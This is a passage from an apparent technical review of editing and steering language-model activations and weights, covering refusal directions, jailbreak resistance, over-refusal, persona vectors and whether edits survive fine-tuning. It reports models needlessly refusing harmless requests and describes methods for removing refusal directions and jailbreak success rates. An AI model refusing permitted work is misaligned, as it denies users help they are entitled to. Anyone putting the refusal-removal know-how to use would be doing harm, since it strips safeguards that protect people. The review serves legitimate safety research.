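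The Alpaca instructions are also an easy test, because few of them sound dangerous. The paper includes no test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where an edit like this would be most likely to cause mistakes.

Most scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little. The largest loss was 4.4 points, for the smallest Qwen model on yes-or-no questions about short passages. TruthfulQA scores rose by 0.7 to 2.9 points in all nine models, whereas Arditi and colleagues had found that removing refusals lowered them.

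### How specific is the safety direction?

ROSI works with very little data. In Qwen2.5 3B, a direction computed from a single pair of prompts raised refusals from 89.8% to 99.1%, almost as much as one computed from 50 pairs. This is surprising because the difference between two prompts reflects their topic and wording as well as their harmfulness, so one would expect the direction to be very noisy.

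A direction taken from one model also worked in another. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B have residual streams of the same width, so Abu Shairah and colleagues could swap their directions. The 14B model's failure rate on WildJailbreak fell from 81.2% to 43.9% with its own direction, and to 34.5% with the 32B model's. They suggest that the larger model may have learned a more distinct representation of safety. But the same direction need not represent the same thing in both models, so it is odd that the 32B model's direction worked better in the 14B model than its own.

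One explanation for both results is that the safety direction is strong and related models happen to share it. Another is that the edit doesn't depend much on the exact direction, and many edits of this size would make these models more cautious. Testing random directions at the same strength would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

Directions also transferred between languages, though unevenly. A direction from English prompts raised Yi 6B's refusal rate for harmful requests in Arabic from 34.6% to 77.8%. One from Arabic prompts raised it only to 50.9%, but raised the rate in English to 100%. The Arabic prompts therefore yielded a usable direction, and the smaller increase in Arabic is probably due to how the model handles Arabic requests.

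### Jailbreaks and uncensored models

A model can refuse nearly all plain harmful requests and still fail on many jailbreaks. After the edit, Qwen2.5 3B refused 99.6% of plain harmful requests but still failed on 61.5% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Its failure rate on DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which typically tell a model to play a character without rules, fell from 52.7% to 6.7%. Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend using ROSI alongside other defences, not in place of them.

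They also tried to restore refusals in four Dolphin models, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety rules. These models refused too rarely for the usual comparison to find a good direction. The researchers therefore used a system prompt to tell each model to refuse harmful requests, computed the direction with that prompt in place, and removed the prompt after the edit.

Safe responses to harmful requests rose from 23.5% to 46.0% in the weakest model and from 65.8% to 100% in the 8B Llama version. The models still answered at least 99.4% of harmless requests. When the researchers computed the direction without the system prompt, the edit made three of the four models less safe.

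The edited 8B model had a perfect score on plain requests, but DAN jailbreaks still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3% before the edit. The 3B Qwen model scored lower on plain requests (86.0%), but DAN's success rate against it fell much further, from 90.3% to 44.0%. Ranking the edited models by how often they refuse plain requests would therefore be misleading about which edit helped most.

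The paper explains this result in two ways. It describes the system prompt as introducing a refusal signal that would otherwise be absent, but also concludes that uncensored models keep a "latent safety direction". The second explanation fits the 8B Llama version best, since its score reached 88.9% even without the system prompt. For the other three, the prompt may have supplied most of the refusal signal that the edit then made permanent.

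### Removing a jailbreak direction

Xu and Sheng tried to improve safety by removing a direction instead of strengthening one. They compared successful jailbreak prompts with ordinary harmful requests, took the difference of means and removed it from the weights. GPT-4 then judged the share of answers that were unsafe:

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.92 → 0.05 |
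| Llama 3 8B | 0.05 → 0.01 | 0.25 → 0.02 |

Unlike in ROSI's comparison, both sets of prompts here ask for something harmful, so the resulting direction should reflect what jailbreaks add, such as role-play or odd formatting. Removing it may make the model respond to a disguised request much as it would to a plain one. But the edit might also make the model worse at legitimate role-play, a possibility Xu and Sheng did not test.

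These figures depend heavily on the choice of jailbreaks. Xu and Sheng's unedited Llama 2 7B gave unsafe answers to 92% of jailbreak prompts, while Abu Shairah and colleagues' unedited copy failed on at most 3.5% in any of their tests. Xu and Sheng do not say whether the jailbreaks used to find the direction resemble those in the test set. If they do, the edit may work less well on new kinds of jailbreak.

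Xu and Sheng found a direction in LLaVA-1.5, the model that describes images, by contrasting harmful prompts it had accepted with harmful prompts it had refused. After they removed this direction, unsafe answers on VLSBench, a safety test for such models, fell from 66.23% to 3.36% in the 7B version and from 35.82% to 1.72% in the 13B version. In their example, the original model discusses how to plan a robbery on the street shown in a photo, and the edited model declines.

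These are the largest improvements in the paper, but Xu and Sheng did not measure needless refusals in any of the "safer" models. They also did not report those models' answer quality or scores on knowledge tests, although they reported both for the style edits. They gave the safety judge only the model's answer, not the request, and instructed it to mark any answer that isn't harmful as safe, so a model that refused every question or replied with nonsense would get a perfect score.

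Strengthening refusals can also cause mistaken ones in models that take images. *Steering to Say No* (2026) trained a vision-language model's activations to shift towards refusal on requests outside a permitted scope. The shift also made the model refuse permitted requests unless training included a separate objective to protect them.

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) rescaled weights instead of orthogonalising them. Their edit changes the 4% of weights in each matrix that are most associated with a bad instruction, such as an order to lie. To limit side effects, they rejected any setting that made a model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, or that reduced its honesty by five points or more when its instructions asked for honesty. Across five models, the edit raised honest answers under orders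 to lie from 63.0% to 84.9%, compared with 78.7% for activation addition and 77.4% for a system prompt asking for honesty.

### Separating mistaken refusals from warranted ones

Work on reducing mistaken refusals began earlier. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (October 2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues tried to remove them without affecting warranted refusals. The Gemma and Llama models they tested are now old, but the idea still illustrates what a single direction can and cannot do.

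They computed two directions by difference of means, each from 128 prompts per group:

warranted refusal = (average on harmful requests) − (average on harmless ones)

mistaken refusal = (average on harmless requests that sound harmful) − (average on harmless ones)

Simply removing the second direction doesn't work, because the two overlap. In Llama 2 7B, removing it stopped nearly all mistaken refusals, but the model also began to answer 46.1% of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted from the mistaken-refusal direction w whatever it shared with the warranted-refusal direction r (a unit vector):

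w' = w − λ r rᵀw

They then rescaled w' to length one and removed that direction from the model. The number λ controls how much of the overlap to subtract, and λ = 1 subtracts all of it.

For example, let r = (1, 0) and w = (0.8, 0.6), and suppose a harmful request produces the activation (5, 0). Removing w directly leaves (1.8, −2.4), so the warranted-refusal component falls from 5 to 1.8. With λ = 1, w' becomes (0, 1) after rescaling, and removing it leaves the activation unchanged. With λ = 0.5, the warranted-refusal component falls to about 3.5.

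The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama 2 7B answered. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of harmless prompts chosen because strong models of the time often refused them.

| Edit | Harmful requests | OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| Remove w | 46.1 | 100 |
| Remove w' with λ = 1 | 3.1 | 65.6 |

The full edit thus fixed more than half of the mistaken refusals with very little loss of safety. The other four models improved less. The share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered rose from 60.9% to 74.2% in Gemma 7B, from 27.3% to 47.6% in Llama 3 8B, from 5.5% to 26.7% in Llama 2 13B and from 4.7% to 30.5% in Llama 2 70B. MMLU scores fell by less than one point in every model.

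Wang and colleagues also tested the edit on two sets of harmless prompts that they had not used to find the direction. Most scores rose, but Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B each dropped by a point on one of the sets, OKTest. The direction probably captures some features of OR-Bench-Hard that other mistaken refusals don't share.

After the edit, Llama 3 8B answered 6.1% of harmful requests, up from 3.1%, according to a stricter judge than the one used for the table. With 128 requests, that is a difference of about four answers, so it could be chance. But the edit could also have weakened warranted refusals, because the method compares the two directions only within a single layer. In Llama 3 8B, the most effective warranted-refusal directions were around layer 13, while the most effective mistaken-refusal directions moved to around layer 24 as λ increased. Making the mistaken-refusal direction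 perpendicular to the warranted-refusal direction at layer 24 does not make it perpendicular to the one from layer 13.

### An adjustable boundary

The setting λ lets a developer choose how cautious the model is. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused at λ = 1. At 0.8 it was friendlier but still advised against it, and one reason it gave was that beheading would harm the fish's health. At 0.6 it gave ordinary kitchen instructions.

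However, at 0.6, the setting that fixed the fish question, the same model also agreed to help design a browser extension that would charge shoppers different prices according to gender, income and ethnicity. It should have refused this request, as it had at 0.8. The models answered more harmful requests as λ fell, and the increase was faster in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B than in Llama 2 13B. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping λ between 0.8 and 1 for the first three.

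They also added the warranted-refusal vector to Llama 2 7B while removing the mistaken one. The model became safer, but it answered fewer borderline requests and did worse on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to as much as 64.6, but the researchers read the answers and found that the model had become more conservative and more likely to decline. A similar effect could explain ROSI's smaller gains on TruthfulQA, so those gains may not mean the edited models know more.

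### Later work on mistaken refusals

More recent research suggests that mistaken refusals do not share a single direction. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks involving sensitive text, such as analysing the sentiment of a violent sentence. The activations grouped mainly by task, and within each task those for mistaken refusals lay close to those for normal answers. The direction from a normal answer to a mistaken refusal differed between translation and sentiment analysis. Mistaken refusals as a whole also varied along more dimensions than warranted ones.

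They compared two ways of steering the model while it ran:

| Method | Mistaken refusals | Warranted refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the general refusal direction | 55% → 25% | 65% → 20% |
| Steer separately for each task | 55% → 0% | 65% → 30% |

The second method is much more precise, as Maskey and colleagues conclude, but it still eliminated more than half of the warranted refusals, which would be unacceptable in most products. The samples were also small, with only 48 mistaken refusals from two tasks. The experiment does not show how Wang and colleagues' edit would have performed, because the first method removed the general refusal direction.

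In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) applied orthogonalisation during training. They found that when Llama 2 7B learns to refuse harmful requests, its weights change mostly along a few directions, and that these changes can also make it more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound similar. Their method removes those directions from the updates for harmless examples, so that learning to answer them stays separate from learning to refuse. It beat the next-best method at reducing mistaken refusals by up to 14% in relative terms. Unlike a one-off edit, it needs further training and labelled examples of each kind of request.

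### Better judgement or more refusing?

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at telling them from harmless ones, or because it has become readier to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics first used for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates the two. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to 13 models. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The model's ability to tell them apart is

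d' = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, with 50% at zero. A second number, the criterion c, is −½[z(H) + z(F)], and it falls as a model becomes readier to refuse. If an edit only makes a model more cautious, H and F rise together, c falls and d' stays the same.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mainly changed c. Telling models to refuse unsafe requests, as opposed to telling them to answer directly, made all 13 readier to refuse, while the effects on d' were smaller and less consistent. They did not test weight edits, but the same formulas can be applied to ROSI's published results:

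| Model | d' | c |
|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 3.5 → 4.6 | 0.88 → −0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.5 → 3.8 | 0.45 → −0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.2 → 3.2 | 0.79 → 0.14 |

All three models became much more likely to refuse. Llama 3.2 1B became no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, the small Qwen model improved slightly, and Yi 6B improved substantially. The Yi result is fragile, though, because small changes in refusal rates near 0% or 100% have a large effect on d', and Yi's final score depends on about 3 missed refusals and 12 mistaken ones. The result also comes from a test that used blatantly harmful requests and everyday ones, which are easy to tell apart.

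Wang and colleagues' edit does better on a harder comparison. In Llama 2 7B, removing w' raised d' from about 1.0 to 2.3, measured on harmful requests and OR-Bench-Hard. Mistaken refusals fell by more than half while warranted ones barely changed, a result that a shift in caution alone could not produce.

Comparisons of released models also show that refusal rates are a poor measure of judgement. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models matched questions about protein design that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at refusing the riskier questions while answering the benign ones, but it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on this measure than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the risky questions.

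Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful along one direction and whether to refuse it along another. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless request as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's assessment of harm. A model could represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, which may be why Wang and colleagues could correct so many mistaken refusals without teaching the model anything new.

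*HARC* (2026) trains models to link the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely. According to the paper, the harmfulness direction comes from activations at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction comes from activations at the tokens that follow it. Abu Shairah and colleagues typically took their "safety direction" from the last token of the whole prompt, so it is probably closer to refusal than to harmfulness. Strengthening it would mainly make a model act more readily on whatever assessment of harm it had already made.

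This would also help explain the Dolphin models. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal representation of harmfulness, so a model that no longer refuses may still distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones. They used this representation to detect unsafe requests, and it matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 across several kinds of jailbreak.

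## How much of a behaviour one direction captures

Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, whereas Arditi and colleagues had attributed refusal to a single direction. Other researchers have since found further directions that affect refusal. Refusal should suit a one-direction edit better than most behaviours, so a personality probably takes several directions too.

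### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found refusal directions by training them instead of averaging activations. They adjusted a vector until adding it made the model refuse and removing it stopped refusals, while penalising changes to the model's answers to harmless requests.

The trained directions affected refusal about as strongly as the difference-of-means directions and did less damage. On TruthfulQA, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unedited, 52.8 without its difference-of-means direction and 56.7 without its trained one. Across seven models, the drop in score was 40% smaller on average with the trained directions. Some of the drop in truthfulness that comes with removing refusal therefore seems to be caused by an imprecise direction.

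The researchers then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They trained sets of perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N so that every mixture of them with non-negative weights would also control refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

They call such a region a concept cone. With two vectors it is a quarter of a plane, and with more it is the higher-dimensional equivalent. They tested 256 random directions from each cone and found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried. As a cone's dimension rose, its weakest directions got worse, and they did so faster in small models. Larger models have wider residual streams, which may leave room for more directions.

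A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has only one refusal mechanism. Suppose a model refuses whenever its components along b₁ and b₂ add up to more than 4, and a harmful request gives (3, 3). Removing b₁ leaves (0, 3), removing b₂ leaves (3, 0), and removing the direction halfway between them leaves (0, 0). Each of these stops the refusal, as does removing any other direction between b₁ and b₂. But refusal in this model depends only on the total, which the halfway direction captures completely.

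### Perpendicular directions can still interact

A better test is whether two directions affect refusal independently. It is tempting to assume that perpendicular directions do, because removing v doesn't change the component along a perpendicular direction r:

rᵀ(x − v vᵀx) = rᵀx

Removing the component of a vector x along v leaves its component along an orthogonal direction r unchanged only at the point of removal, because later layers compute their outputs from the altered vector. Suppose x has a component of 4 along v and 1 along r, and the next layer adds half of the component along v to the component along r. The component along r normally rises to 3, but it stays at 1 if the component along v has been removed.

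Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means and ran 128 harmful requests through the model. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. Wang and colleagues' method for protecting warranted refusals makes two directions perpendicular in only one layer, so the two could still interact in this way.

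The researchers therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing one doesn't change how closely the activations align with the other at any layer. The researchers found several directions that were independent of the difference of means and of one another. Each reduced refusals more than a random vector did, although directions found later had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing only the first made the model comply with roughly a third of harmful requests.

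Independent directions are much better evidence than a cone is that refusal involves several mechanisms. Removing an independent direction reduces refusals but leaves the usual refusal direction as strong as before, so refusal must also depend on something else. The effects of removing independent directions also added up, whereas removing differences of means from several layers together was no better than removing one.

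In Gemma 2 2B, it took four independent directions to outperform the single difference-of-means direction. The researchers trained all their directions on the same target answers, so different targets might reveal further mechanisms.

### Separating harm from refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, asked what the usual refusal direction represents. They sorted requests into four groups according to whether each was harmful and whether the model refused it. The usual direction compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so it combines two changes:

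refused harmful − answered harmless = (refused harmful − refused harmless) + (refused harmless − answered harmless)

The first bracket changes the harmfulness and the second changes the refusal. Joad and colleagues compared contrasts like these by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. These are averages from one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

| Contrast | What changes | Similarity to the usual direction |
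|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful − answered harmless, from new samples | Harm and refusal | 0.92 |
| Refused harmful − answered harmful | Refusal | 0.47 |
| Refused harmless − answered harmless | Refusal | 0.10 |

The last two figures would be close to 1 if the usual direction represented refusal alone, but only about a tenth of the distance between refused and answered harmless requests lies along it. The two contrasts that change only refusal also had a similarity of only 0.28 to each other. Arditi and colleagues had acknowledged that their direction might represent harm or danger, and these measurements suggest that it partly does.

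However, the harmful requests the model answered were probably milder or better disguised than those it refused, and the harmless requests it refused probably sounded more dangerous than those it answered. So the contrasts meant to isolate refusal also reflect the content of the requests. The direction for mistaken refusals was less stable as well. Its similarity to the usual direction was 0.39 in a check against XSTest, a benchmark for mistaken refusals, so the size of the separation is uncertain.

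Removing the usual refusal direction could reduce mistaken refusals even if it has a low similarity to the direction for mistaken refusals. Maskey and colleagues more than halved mistaken refusals by removing a general refusal direction. An interaction in later layers could explain this even if the two directions were perpendicular where the researchers measured them.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

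Joad and colleagues also computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of request that a model should decline or question. Some were harmful, such as requests for hate speech or help with a crime. Others lacked necessary information, asked for something a text model cannot do, or treated the model as a person.

The similarity between pairs of directions varied widely. The directions for hate speech and crime were the most similar (0.92), while a general safety direction was almost perpendicular to the one for incomplete questions (0.13). Directions recomputed from different prompts of the same kind usually had similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise can't explain these differences.

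When the researchers added any of the 11 directions to the activations, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. They conclude that steering works as a single control for refusal, whichever direction is used. But their main comparison used such strong settings that Gemma refused at least 93% of harmless requests with every direction, which left little room for the directions to differ. At a lower strength, it refused 91–99% of harmful requests but 38–82% of harmless ones, depending on the direction.

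The choice of direction also affected the reasons the models gave for refusing. Gemma cited its limitations as an AI in every refusal when steered along the direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person. It always cited safety or ethics when steered along the general safety direction. The difference was smaller in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

Differences between the directions were clearer when the researchers removed one, as weight orthogonalisation does. They projected a safety direction out of Gemma and tested it on requests it had previously refused. It still refused 34–45% of those in the four kinds unrelated to safety, such as questions that make no sense and requests to draw a picture, but only 0–15% in the safety-related kinds.

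The paper's evidence for a shared core of refusal is weaker than its main results suggest. According to those results, a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal overturned 70–87% of refusals in three models. But the appendix gives those figures for other selections of prompts, and the mixture's averages are only 35–46%.

Removing one well-chosen direction is enough to stop most safety refusals in these models, but the models do not represent refusal as a single direction. Other directions affect refusal independently, the usual direction reflects harm as well as refusal, and removing it leaves some kinds of refusal largely intact. All of these models are old, so the experiments provide little evidence about how many directions matter in current ones.

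### Fifty behaviours

For behaviours other than refusal, most of the evidence comes from activation addition. Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, also circulated as *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in five categories. They added a difference of means to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results with a prompt telling the model who or what to be. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. These are the averages for four of the categories:

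| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

In the fifth category, style and format, steering could induce double spacing but was unreliable for capital letters. The paper lists fine-tuning as a third method but reports no results for it.

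Steering thus matched prompting on personality and misaligned behaviour but did much worse on specific identities. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. Yet the same model scored 89.1 when prompted to be a public figure, so it already had the necessary knowledge. The steering vector failed to make the model use that knowledge, much as Xu and Sheng's edit failed with the orchid botanist.

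The personality score may be high partly because chat models are usually agreeable and conscientious by default. The comparison gives no scores for the model without steering or a persona prompt, so it doesn't show how much the vector added.

The ranking of the categories is also uncertain. In Bas and Novak's separate test of steering strengths, archetypes and format had the highest peak scores, while personality and misaligned behaviour peaked lower. They don't explain why this differs from their main comparison. Public figures did worst in both tests, so that result is more certain.

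Steering also damaged the answers. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and their coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. Steering scored over 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, but this result is hard to interpret because a model that no longer responds to the question properly may make things up for that reason alone.

### Persona vectors

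Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced persona vectors in 2025, in work from Anthropic. A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait, and a largely automatic procedure produces it from a written description of the trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait, subtracting it weakens the trait, and measuring activations along it can reveal changes in a model's character. Developers could use it to detect and counteract an unwanted trait that a model picked up during fine-tuning.

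*The Assistant Axis* (2026) later used the same procedure to find vectors for 240 traits, including "speculative", "dramatic" and "acerbic". For each trait, a frontier model wrote five pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The researchers collected 2,400 answers under each type of instruction and scored them from 0 to 100. They kept a trait only if enough of the paired answers differed by at least 50 points, which excluded traits for which the model ignored the instructions.

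Zeng and colleagues' study of 53 traits, described earlier, gives a better idea of which vectors work as controls. The nine traits associated with carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and being goal-oriented, were already strong in both models, and steering hardly changed them. This is partly a ceiling effect, because a trait that already scores 95 out of 100 cannot gain ten points.

Some researchers hope to build whole personalities by combining vectors. *PERSONA* (2026) extracts ten, one for each end of the five standard personality traits. It scales, adds and subtracts them, and adjusts the mixture during a conversation.

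Zeng and colleagues combined steering vectors for all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B. In 120 of these pairs, the model showed neither trait strongly without steering. Steering towards both traits produced both in 35 of the 120 pairs, while one trait dominated in 45. In the other 40, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when the model was steered towards each alone. This did not happen in any pair that included a trait the model already showed strongly.

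They take this as evidence that a model's default traits act as anchors, but the strength of the steering could also explain some of the failures. They added both vectors at full strength in the same layer, which usually moves the activations further than either vector would alone. The study has no control that adds one trait vector together with a random vector of the same length, which would help to separate interference between traits from overload.

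### Trained personality adapters

*Persona Cartography* (2026) puts personality into the weights through training. For each of the five standard traits, the researchers trained one low-rank adapter to strengthen it and another to suppress it, in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. An adapter adds a learned change ΔW to a matrix, and a number k sets its strength:

W' = W + kΔW

Across six models, the target trait mostly rose or fell steadily with k. A negative k reversed the effect, so an adapter trained to strengthen neuroticism could also suppress it. Adding the changes from two adapters produced roughly the sum of their effects. At moderate strengths, scores on capability tests fell little, if at all.

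The adapters also affected behaviour that matters for safety. The neuroticism adapters changed how much frustration a model showed when given impossible problems, and the agreeableness adapters affected sycophancy.

But some of these effects came from the training procedure itself rather than the intended trait. The researchers trained a control adapter with the same procedure and an instruction not to vary on any of the five traits. With this adapter, Llama 3.1 8B apologised almost as often for mistakes it hadn't made as it did with the agreeableness adapter.

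Adapters reduced to rank one still had strong effects on personality, so a rank-one change to each matrix is enough to give a model a personality trait. Weight orthogonalisation also makes rank-one changes, but with much less freedom. Both kinds of change have the form W' = W + u vᵀ. In an adapter, u and v can be trained separately for every matrix, so the adapter can write along dozens of different directions across the whole model. Amplification uses the same direction r for u in every matrix, and v then has to be aWᵀr.

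### What carries over to a weight edit

An experiment with activation addition can show that later layers respond to a push along a direction. Amplification also requires the model to already write a component along that direction with the right sign, because it scales the existing component instead of adding a constant. The traits that gained most in Zeng and colleagues' study were ones the model showed weakly by default, and for these the component may be small or have the wrong sign. Steering results are therefore least reliable as a guide to amplification for the traits that steering changes most. Xu and Sheng's pessimistic Llama shows that amplification can work on such traits, but each trait needs its own test.

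Removal may suit traits a model already shows by default, such as verbosity or over-caution. Something the weights write must produce these habits, and an edit can try to delete it. Zeng and colleagues measured only how far vectors could strengthen traits, so their results don't show which defaults an edit could remove.

Trained adapters are closer to a weight edit because they act through matrices and respond to the input. Their success shows that small, reversible weight changes can control personality, but it doesn't show that a difference of means will identify the right changes.

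### Why a direction fails

An edit may fail because the direction is badly estimated. Zeng and colleagues couldn't steer the trait "evil" in gpt-oss-20b by the usual procedure, because the model refused to write the examples needed to compute a direction. They then took a direction from a fine-tuned version of the model that would write them. The original model could already produce the behaviour, since adding this direction raised its average score for evil to as much as 62 out of 100, although individual answers varied widely.

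Refusal directions can be just as sensitive to the choice of prompts. Joad and colleagues computed two directions for Gemma from different selections of requests in the same dataset. Removing one overturned 1.8% of the model's refusals, and removing the other overturned 75.8%. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour has no usable direction. Bas and Novak also found that, for a vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples could be used at higher strengths before the answers became incoherent.

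Alternatively, the behaviour may need several directions. The average change may then be a poor guide to individual prompts, even if it is measured accurately. If two prompts need changes of (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average, (2, 0), approximates both well, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to each. If they need (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and its similarity to each is only 0.32. Adding more prompts of the same two kinds would not raise this similarity.

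*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that, across 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training examples pointed in similar directions. The thesis also compared vectors computed from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of vector tended to be hard to steer with the others, so rewriting the prompts probably wouldn't have helped much with those behaviours.

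The thesis also found that steering worked better when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the direction. Bas and Novak found no such relationship (a correlation of −0.05), but they measured only the gap between the two averages, while the thesis also accounted for how much the activations varied around those averages. A gap of 3 separates two groups well if each varies by about 1, but poorly if each varies by 10.

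An edit can remove several directions at once, but this won't be enough if the right change depends on the question, as it does for questions about a public figure. An instruction or a trained adapter can adjust the model's behaviour to the question in ways that removing a fixed set of directions cannot.

Finally, the model may lack the behaviour. No direction can make a model recite a biography it has never learned, so the information has to come from training or the prompt. Prompting can also help test whether the model has the behaviour. If an instruction produces it, the problem lies in the direction or the edit. A failed instruction is less informative, because a model may refuse to show a behaviour it is capable of, as gpt-oss-20b did with evil.

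## Whether an edited behaviour survives further training

People who download an open model often train it further on their own data, and this training might undo edits the developer made to the weights before release. Glass and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with one edit that removes a behaviour and one that strengthens it.

### Two edits, two kinds of training

They edited five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The first edit suppressed refusals, completely in the three Llama models and by an amount that varied between layers in SOLAR 10.7B and Qwen3 14B. The second, brevity amplification, enlarges whatever a model writes to its activations along a direction for short answers. They found that direction by comparing activations on prompts that invite long answers, such as "Explain the stock market", with and without an added request for a very brief summary.

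The refusal test used 100 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether the edited model refused. The brevity test measured the number of tokens in answers to 300 open-ended questions, each of which also asked for a very brief answer. It therefore shows how much the edit shortens answers when the model has already been told to be brief, but not whether the edited model is brief without that instruction.

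Both edits worked. The mean refusal rate fell from 0.90 to 0.06, and the mean answer length fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens.

The researchers then trained each edited model in two ordinary ways, allowing all the weights to change:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** teaches a model to reproduce example answers. They used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers. By their estimate, about 0.1% of the answers are refusals, which would be roughly 260 examples.
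- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback** has the model write its own answers, which a separate reward model scores, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset. The model saw no example refusals, but the reward model gave harmful answers low scores.

Neither dataset was meant to counteract the edits, but both put a little pressure on the model to refuse. Glass and colleagues wanted this, because training unrelated to refusal would be a poor test of whether the edits last.

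### How much of the effect remained

Their preservation score is the share of an edit's effect that is left after training:

preservation = (original value − value after training) / (original value − value after the edit)

For example, Llama 3.1 8B refused 96% of harmful requests before the edit, 1% after it and 51% after supervised fine-tuning. Its score is (0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47, so about half of the edit's effect remained. A score of 0 means the behaviour has returned to its original level, and a score above 1 means training strengthened the edit's effect.

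These are the refusal rates, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |

These are the mean answer lengths, in tokens:

| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
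|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |

On average, 31% of the refusal edit's effect remained after supervised fine-tuning and 98% after reinforcement learning. For the brevity edit, the averages were 73% after supervised fine-tuning and 103% after reinforcement learning.

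Preservation after supervised fine-tuning differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. For refusal, it ranged from −4% in SOLAR to 56% in Llama 3 8B. For brevity, it was at least 100% in all three Llama models, 29% in Qwen3 and −3% in SOLAR, so the average of 73% isn't typical of any of them. Qwen3's low score makes the change look larger than it was, because its answers were very short to begin with and training added only about ten tokens.

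### What training does without an edit

The preservation score compares each trained model with the original model, which had no further training, so some of the difference may come from the training alone. Glass and colleagues checked this by training unedited copies too.

Supervised fine-tuning raised the unedited SOLAR model's refusal rate from 60% to 79%. The edited copy refused 62% of requests after the same training, so the edit still had some effect. The gap between the two copies shrank from 56 points before training to 17 points afterwards, so about 30% of the effect remained. Comparing the edited copy with the unedited model's original 60% rate gives −4% instead. Using the unedited model's rate after training as the baseline raises the average for all five models from 31% to 38%.

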